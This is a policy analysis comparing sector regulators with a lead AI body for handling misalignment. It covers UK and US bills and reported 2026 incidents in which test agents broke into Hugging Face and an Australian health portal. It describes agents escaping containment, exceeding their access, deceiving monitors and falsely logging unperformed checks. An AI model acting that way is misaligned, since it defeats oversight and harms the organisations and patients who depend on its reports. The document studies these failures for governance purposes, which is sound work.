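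A week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled a clause on AI incidents, and accounts differ on how far it reaches. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That would give central government a power over developers that sector regulators lack, without setting up an AI regulator. *Cyber security*, an opinion article by Jack Miller of the security company HelmGuard, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, which the government could use only after something had gone wrong. The clause's reach will depend largely on secondary legislation, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says will follow consultation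 with industry.

In the House of Lords, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out much of the economy. Lord Holmes supported him and recalled his own earlier bill for a single AI regulator. The government is rejecting the single-regulator model, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. But Prime Minister Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI advances, Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported on November 30.

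### The White House framework

The United States has made a shorter and firmer case for relying on existing regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of legislative recommendations sent to Congress on March 20, advises that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Instead, Congress should support "sector-specific AI applications" through industry-led standards and existing regulators with subject-matter expertise. This advice appears in a part on innovation and American dominance in AI, alongside proposals for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, and for wider access to federal data.

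The White House's recommendations do not mention misalignment or loss of control. The closest one is that national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and make plans to deal with "potential concerns", including by consulting developers. Those concerns could generously be read to include a model that escapes its developer, but technical capacity and plans do not give an agency the power to stop a training run.

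The White House framework also does not say who would coordinate the existing regulators. If a bank regulator found a fault in a model that hospitals were also using, the framework names no office that would have to pass on the warning or decide which regulator should lead. The British white paper at least assigned officials to look for gaps, though it is unclear whether a coordinating office could make separate agencies act.

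Existing regulators would oversee AI "applications", meaning the uses of AI in their fields, while Congress would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, against developers. The recommendations therefore leave training mostly to industry standards and any federal law that already applies. This may be deliberate, since the administration wants to keep burdens on developers low. Someone who believes that misalignment begins in training would need a further reason to accept this arrangement.

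The White House warns against "fifty discordant" state standards but accepts many federal regulators with different rules. These positions are compatible if each federal regulator deals with different products, as banking and medicines regulators usually do, whereas fifty state laws could all apply to the same chatbot. This distinction is less clear for general-purpose models, because their developers may face the rules of several fields.

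### Acting now, and failing separately

Supporters of sector regulators say that existing bodies can act while legislators are still arguing about a new one. British experience partly supports them. The government produced a clause one week after Narayan's speech because it had a suitable bill in Parliament. The separate AI bill expected in late 2024 has never appeared, even in draft.

But Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, in 2023 without waiting for a law. Giving a body legal powers takes years, and an existing regulator that needed new powers over developers would wait about as long. Existing regulators are therefore faster only when they can act under the laws they already have.

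Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue more generally against central bodies, which they describe as slow to create and sometimes brittle afterwards. They write about international institutions. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years, and it took another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. A national legislature does not need the consent of 125 governments, so these delays are weak evidence of how long Congress or Parliament would take.

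Cihon and colleagues' argument about brittleness applies better to this question. An institution can keep following its original design after the problem has changed, as the International Labour Organization did when it struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. The failure of a central body also affects many issues at once. If it fails publicly, it may discredit better proposals that come later, and if it survives without achieving much, it may stand in their way. A system of many bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once. Cihon and colleagues add that a single body may be easier to lobby, and the American policy writer Dean Ball also makes capture a main part of his case against a central AI regulator.

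Having several regulators protects against error only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same developer's assurances, or on tests by UK AISI, one false assurance or flawed test can mislead them all. Relying on UK AISI would also have been a problem in 2026, when the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Regulators are better protected when they also run their own checks.

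A second benefit of variety is that regulators can learn from one another. One regulator might require a person to approve each of an agent's decisions, while another lets the agent act and inspects a sample of its work afterwards. If one rule catches more errors, other regulators can copy it. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), a scholarly assessment of the white paper, supports this hope, concluding that a sector-led approach could produce new forms of governance suited to their settings. It also warns about a growing emphasis in central government on promoting innovation by weakening checks. Regulators will learn little from one another's rules if ministers push them all in the same direction or if nobody compares the results.

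Cihon and colleagues also describe disadvantages of separate bodies, which compete for the same few experts and can adopt conflicting policies. For years, governments acting under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A similar conflict could arise if a privacy regulator told a hospital to delete an AI agent's logs while a safety regulator needed to examine them.

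The three researchers do not oppose centralisation. They reject the argument that AI is too varied for one body to govern, pointing out that countries have energy and environment ministries whose subjects are just as hard to define. They conclude that brittleness depends far more on an institution's design than on whether it is central, and they suggest expiry dates, periodic renegotiation and rules framed as broad principles. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme already has the first of these, a seven-year limit. Their argument is therefore more a reason to design a lead institution carefully than to do without one.

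### One agent in a bank, a hospital and a power company

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose agent and rewards it when its records show that every task is complete. The agent learns to record every task as complete, whether or not it has done the work. Three British organisations then use it. A bank has it review unusual payments, a National Health Service hospital in England has it check prescriptions against patients' allergies, and an electricity distributor has it test the backups of its control computers. In each place, the agent logs checks it never made.

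The table shows the existing rules that come closest to covering each case.

| | Bank | Hospital | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | "Payment reviewed" | "Allergies checked" | "Backup tested" |
| Rule | Financial Conduct Authority rules on governance, operational resilience, accountability and treatment of consumers | Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | NIS Regulations 2018 |
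| Regulator | Financial Conduct Authority | The health department | Ofgem, the energy regulator, with the energy department |
| What it could order | An independent review, or limits on the activity until the bank fixes the problem | Information, an inspection, and repairs to weak systems | Information, an inspection, and repairs to weak systems |

These rules were still in force in late 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority said its existing requirements apply equally to products and services that use AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). The NIS Regulations place security duties on essential services, including electricity suppliers and distributors, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for health and energy, but IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human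 control, Burnham warns* still described it as upcoming at the start of December.

The bank case shows the sector approach at its best. A bank that cannot rely on its own records has a governance problem, whether the cause is misalignment, a bad configuration or a criminal, so the Financial Conduct Authority can restrict the activity before anyone knows why the records are false. The accountability rules also make named senior managers responsible for parts of the bank, so the inquiry would begin with an identifiable person.

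Sector knowledge also helps with detection. If an agent has falsified its log, an inspector who reads only the log will find nothing wrong. But a bank examiner can compare the log with the payments ledger, a pharmacist can see that a patient received a drug listed as an allergy, and an engineer can try to restore the backup. A laboratory that tests models before release would probably not design any of these checks. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, can also uncover such problems, and it can attach conditions to a hospital's registration.

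The hospital and power cases fit the law less well. The NIS Regulations protect the computer systems that essential services rely on, mainly against attacks and failures. The agent's false entries do make the hospital's data unreliable, but the hospital installed the agent itself, so it is not an intruder. The duty to report covers incidents that significantly disrupt the service, so the distributor may have nothing to report if the power stays on and no backup is needed that month. The new bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but a false log entry is not really an attack.

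The new AI clause may not help much either. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, he replied that he might have to write to her. Miller says that when HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, and he doubts anyone would have noticed them without monitoring. Under the bill, reporting such near misses would be voluntary at most.

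Each regulator can give orders to the organisation it oversees, but under these rules none can order the developer to retrain the agent. Their orders could still pressure the developer, which would not want to lose its customers in banking, health and energy. The pressure would be weaker if the three organisations handled the problem quietly, because other customers would have no reason to stop using the agent. Even a financial regulator may want help from outside its sector. In November, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, which supervises the largest British banks, called for more international cooperation to test new AI models.

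## One body for model development, sector regulators for use

A third position divides the work. One public body oversees how companies train frontier models and use them internally, while sector regulators (and, in the United States, the states) oversee what everyone else does with the models. This division is meant to address two problems in the example of the false logs. None of the three regulators could order the developer to retrain its agent, and a body that oversaw only developers would not have thought to compare a hospital's log with its patients' allergies. The European Union already has a version of this split. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other systems.

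This position requires someone to decide where development ends and use begins, which is difficult because many companies do some of both.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. It grew out of their 269-page draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so the two sponsors split it into smaller bills and put the safety rules for the largest models in a separate one.

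The FRONTIER Act covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Hawley–Blumenthal programme. Developers' duties increase with their size, measured by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | A public report with each new or substantially modified model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
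| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

A company falls into the upper tiers only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A company that had spent $20 billion on training but earned less than $50 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would need no safety framework or verifier and would not have to report regularly on internal use, even if it used its models only internally. The government could still halt its work in an emergency.

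The official in charge could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

### Catastrophes, loss of control and deception

Most of the bill's duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help with a weapon that was not publicly available, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

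Misalignment could lead to any of these except perhaps the first, which mainly describes misuse. But the single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model's small errors across thousands of hospitals injured far more than 50 people in total, the bill would probably not treat that as a catastrophe.

The bill is broader about what developers must report. A "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model's weights and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is harmed, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, again even without harm. Developers do not have to report deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

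The bill does not define loss of control, although existing definitions differ widely. The developer would be the first to judge whether an incident had occurred, because its duty to report begins once it has reason to believe that one has. It would then have 72 hours to report the incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role a day after discovering it. That was within the bill's deadline, so the bill would have made the report compulsory but no faster. Hugging Face could have alerted the government days earlier, because the bill would also let members of the public report incidents. But the official who receives the reports must review those from developers and only "may" review the others. This bill would not protect employees from dismissal for reporting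 a developer.

After the intrusion, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would address the cause more directly than a reporting deadline.

### The Under Secretary and the private verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system. Within 180 days of enactment, the official would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing verifiers, and decide what counts as a substantial modification of a model. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and keep a public register of large developers. About every three months, each large developer would submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. This requirement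 improves on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose ban on release does not cover internal use.

Private firms, called independent verification organisations, would do most of the inspection. The Under Secretary would not have a laboratory, and the bill does not require government staff to test models. Each very large developer would have to hire one of these firms and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. After receiving the report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another seven days to give its opinion of those plans. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

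The bill treats precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could be expert at finding deceptive behaviour but no better than anyone else at weighing the value of a new medicine against a small chance of disaster. The Commons business committee would leave ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, since they at least have to defend the decision in public.

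Verifiers would have a reason to be candid. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

### Orders to stop

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that is present or impending. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement.

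The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but could act without notice if there was no time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and to continue the restriction the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before it expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

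These limits make it hard for an emergency measure to become a permanent ban, but they could be too short for a suspected case of misalignment. Anthropic had full access to its models and still took from July to September to revise its explanation of why they had broken out of their tests. If the Secretary had not reached a written finding by day 45, they would have to let the order lapse, and could not issue a second provisional order for the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

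Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Much misalignment, including most of the events that Stix and colleagues call deviations, would not meet the threshold for an emergency order. If a developer found that its newest model had been disabling the company's monitoring during internal use, the developer would probably have to report this, but the Secretary could not stop the model without finding that the model was likely to contribute soon to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The verifier could recommend changes, and the Attorney General could sue a developer that broke its own published framework, but both would take longer than an emergency order.

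### The only federal route

The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official imposed such a restriction in any other way, courts could not enforce it and the developer could sue to have it lifted.

Events in June may explain the clause. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then rescinded them at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to give written reasons, grant a hearing on request and face court review if it made the order final. A president could still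 act on other grounds, such as foreign policy, and a court would have to decide whether those were the real grounds.

The clause provides the single decision-maker that supporters of a lead institution want, but if the Secretary hesitated, nobody else in the federal government could act on the same ground. The President can fire the Secretary at will, so a president who dismissed the danger could in practice leave the power unused.

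The clause could also weaken the sector regulators, whose role the third position is supposed to preserve. Suppose a federal bank regulator learned that an agent used by dozens of banks might transfer huge sums without approval, and ordered the banks to disconnect it. The banks are not frontier developers, so the regulator could argue that the clause did not apply. But the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and the order would limit that availability. If the regulator gave the threat of a billion-dollar loss as a main reason, the developer could argue that only the Secretary of Commerce had the power to act. A court might reject that argument, but a regulator that had to act quickly would want to avoid the dispute, and would be safer citing the banks' poor record-keeping instead.

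### Who would hold the six duties

The table sets out the division in the bill as introduced.

| Duty | Development and internal use | Use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the problem | Licensed verifiers for very large developers and yearly auditors for large ones | Sector regulators and states |
| Being told of incidents | The Under Secretary, with copies to state attorneys general who ask for them | Sector regulators and states, under their own laws |
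| Making rules | The Under Secretary | Sector regulators, and states for deployers and users |
| Ordering a stop | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Sector regulators, on other grounds |
| Running the response across agencies | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Answering to the legislature | The Secretary on emergency orders, and the Under Secretary through a yearly report on incidents | Each regulator for its own field |

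The duties to look for misalignment and to receive reports of it are the best developed, at least for the largest companies. States could no longer write their own rules for developers, but their attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the federal reporting rules.

The bill names nobody to lead when a faulty model causes trouble in several sectors at once. The Under Secretary would not have to warn bank or hospital regulators about an incident report, and those regulators would not have to share their findings with the Under Secretary. Congress would receive copies of emergency orders within three days, but the Under Secretary's yearly report would contain only anonymised totals, so a committee could learn from it how many models had escaped control but not which ones.

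### An office in one line

The most common practical objection to the bill concerns the Under Secretary's office. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The bill authorises no budget for the office and no special pay for technical experts, and the only fees it allows would cover the cost of registering developers. The official would have 180 days to hire staff and write three sets of regulations.

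Earlier proposals were more careful. A 2024 bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, devoted a section to creating an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal would have written the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI models, then known as CAISI, into law under a director chosen by the Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The Russian newspaper report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) puts the centre's proposed budget at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

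The FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre, which lost senior staff in 2026. A separate bill, which the House Science Committee (2026) approved in June, would establish the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. If both bills became law, one Commerce office would have the staff who can test models and another would have the legal powers over developers, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act would make them cooperate.

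Trahan began to revise the bill in November. Her revision would reportedly create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, which would answer the complaint about the one-line office, though not necessarily the one about money. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's legislation before then. No text of the revised bill had appeared by late November.

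### What the states would keep

The limits on state law were the most disputed part of the proposal from the start. The June draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported, but left them free to regulate deployment and use. More than 200 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress asking it to remove the ban, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

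The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban on state laws to three subjects: publishing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect children and enforce general laws, but the ban no longer had a time limit. The sponsors aimed it at laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Rep. Trahan's office names in its *Section-by-Section Summary*.

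Under the November revision, federal rules would override only weaker state rules, so states could keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that failed in 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden both requirements. Under the November revision, Utah's 15-day deadline would presumably be replaced by the federal 72 hours, but a more demanding safety plan requirement could stand. Rules that differ in kind are harder to compare, and the courts would probably have to decide whether a public plan with no auditor is stricter than a confidential report with one.

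New York, by contrast, is putting its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office in December 2025 when she signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same 10^26 threshold. An existing regulator can therefore oversee developers without a new agency. The arrangement also brings the two kinds of oversight together for finance, because officials who examine a bank's use of a model would work in the same department as those who receive reports from the model's developer. Hospitals and power companies would still have other regulators.

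### Other ways to draw the line

Rival bills in Congress divide the work differently. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it, because the intrusion began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. If Congress passed both Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act as written, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no power to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe. To prevent this, Lieu's bill would have to refer expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

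Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act puts the boundary between development and use at release. The National Security Agency would examine powerful models for up to 60 days before developers deployed them, under rules from the Commerce Department, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would focus on cyber threats and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A model that could cause harm on its own initiative might fail because of its hacking skill, but the agency would have no specific duty to check for misaligned goals. Developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline.

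In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act, whose weaknesses are largely in its detailed wording.

### Between the layers

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes companies that develop models from companies that only use them, but many companies fit neither description.

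A hospital supplier might download a frontier model whose weights are public and train it further on medical records. The bill counts the computing power for a model's "original training run" as well as for later changes, but it is unclear whether this includes a run by another company. If it does, a small supplier that spent a few thousand dollars on the change could become a frontier developer, with a duty to report on catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the supplier has no federal duties. The original developer must report on its own modifications, but it may never learn about this one, even though the extra training could have given the model the wrong aim.

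State law might not fill the gap. The bill's ban on state incident reporting protects any company that "trains" or "owns" an AI model, however small. So the hospital supplier could be too small for the federal rules and still be exempt from state reporting rules. A state could regulate how hospitals use the supplier's model, but could not easily require the supplier to report that the model had escaped control. The November revision would help only if its federal minimum left states free to cover companies below the federal threshold.

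Emergency orders would apply more widely than the reporting rules. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. A hospital supplier running its own downloaded copy might not fall into any of these groups, so an order could cover the supplier's model without clearly binding the supplier.

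The agent that falsified its logs in a bank, a hospital and a power company exposes another gap. Its developer might have to report an agent that deceived the developer's own monitoring, but this agent deceived customers. Unless the false entries amounted to loss of control or caused a catastrophe, nobody would have to tell the Under Secretary, whose office is the only federal one with authority over the developer. Each sector regulator could find its own false log, but the Under Secretary might hear nothing and so miss the kind of pattern that a single overseer of developers was supposed to notice. Adding deception of users to the list of reportable incidents and requiring sector regulators to pass on suspected model faults would help close this gap.

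Agents built from several models are harder still. Suppose a power company's contractor builds an agent in which one developer's model plans the work, another's writes commands for the grid, and a third model checks the results. The planner is rewarded for finishing quickly, the second model follows the planner's instructions, and the checker tends to approve confident explanations. The agent skips a safety test and causes a blackout, although each model behaved acceptably when its developer's verifier examined it.

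No verifier would have assessed the combination, because each one works for a single developer. The FRONTIER Act does not count harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, and each developer could claim this about its own model. The contractor would have no federal duties if it had only assembled the parts. The energy regulator would have clear authority over the power company and could require it to test the whole agent before connecting it to the grid. But the regulator could not inspect the three models or make their developers change them, and the bill would give it no right to ask the Under Secretary to do so.

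## Do existing regulators cover the places where misalignment appears?

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and one of them had entered an Australian government health portal in June. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. In each case the developer was running the agents, rather than a bank, hospital or power company, and sector regulators have the least authority over agents that developers run themselves.

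### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the source for the report to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the internet and exchanges messages against the rules | One OpenAI team |
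| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contains the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public and law enforcement |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping test runs | OpenAI |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents and announces its role | Hugging Face and the public |

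OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

In the United States, the closest thing to a legal duty to report was California's frontier AI law, SB 53. According to CounselStack's copy of the text, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), and the attack injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer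 to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' conduct met that test, and it is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report.

The California legislature found that timely reporting is essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Requiring reports only when there is an injury works against that purpose. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of lost control even if no harm resulted, but its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which is separate from the Justice Department's task force, is also reviewing incident reporting.

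California does get some information in advance. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. But the law does not give the office power to halt a test.

No American regulator had a clear power to stop this one either. An order to stop would have been useful after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, because the agents were active inside OpenAI's network until July 19 and gained control of a research cluster there. But nobody outside OpenAI knew which company to send it to. OpenAI stopped the runs itself. OpenAI (2026) said on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and was briefing its own safety committee.

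A regulator with regular access to OpenAI's records might have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team had noticed the unauthorised messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the messages' significance. This happened within a single organisation, and a lead institution with its testers in one office and its enforcement staff in another could fail in the same way.

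OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated with outside security specialists. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour, but only at OpenAI's request and only for the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, so the independent investigation left out the weeks when an outsider might have found the problem in time.

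Government inquiries came later. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the intrusion in September, according to Axios. On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency, which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A Senate inquiry can expose what happened but cannot order a company to change. The FTC can seek such an order, usually after a long investigation.

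California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance claim (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim requires him to prove anything about the agents' aims. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

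Bonta's suit is the best evidence that existing law can cover a developer's internal testing. If he wins, a court could order OpenAI to change its practices regardless of what caused the attack. But he filed the suit four months after the intrusion, and he would have had little basis for it if OpenAI and Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending in an internal test. Most of this timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. Dates are in Australian time; it was June 18 in the United States when the breach took place.

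| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | Nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI finds the breach in a review of past tests and training runs | OpenAI |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Nobody until the next day |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
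| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency |
| September 17 | The agency's security chief briefs political staff | Advisers to the minister for government services |
| September 19 | The minister's staff inform other ministers' offices | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
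| September 24 | The government announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government, at least 29 of them after it had documented the breach. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

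No law required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Services Australia could switch off its own portal, but no Australian body had a clear power to stop an internal test at an American company. The test had ended by September, so an Australian regulator could have done more good by requiring OpenAI to search its records for other breaches and correct the model's behaviour.

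The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach late because Services Australia had treated it as an ordinary vulnerability. On September 19, an official in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief said no, because the work so far had been "from a cyber incident perspective". A briefing for the minister the day before had rated the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The briefing may have been right about the damage, but the low rating made it less likely that anyone would ask why the agent had behaved as it did.

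Services Australia also failed to notice the breach when it happened. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency's failure suggests that organisations harmed by an AI agent cannot be relied on to notice and report the harm. It shows little about how a regulator would perform, because Services Australia runs the portal and does not regulate health care.

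By October, OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The search used about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day. Health and banking regulators do not have those records, and few could afford to search them.

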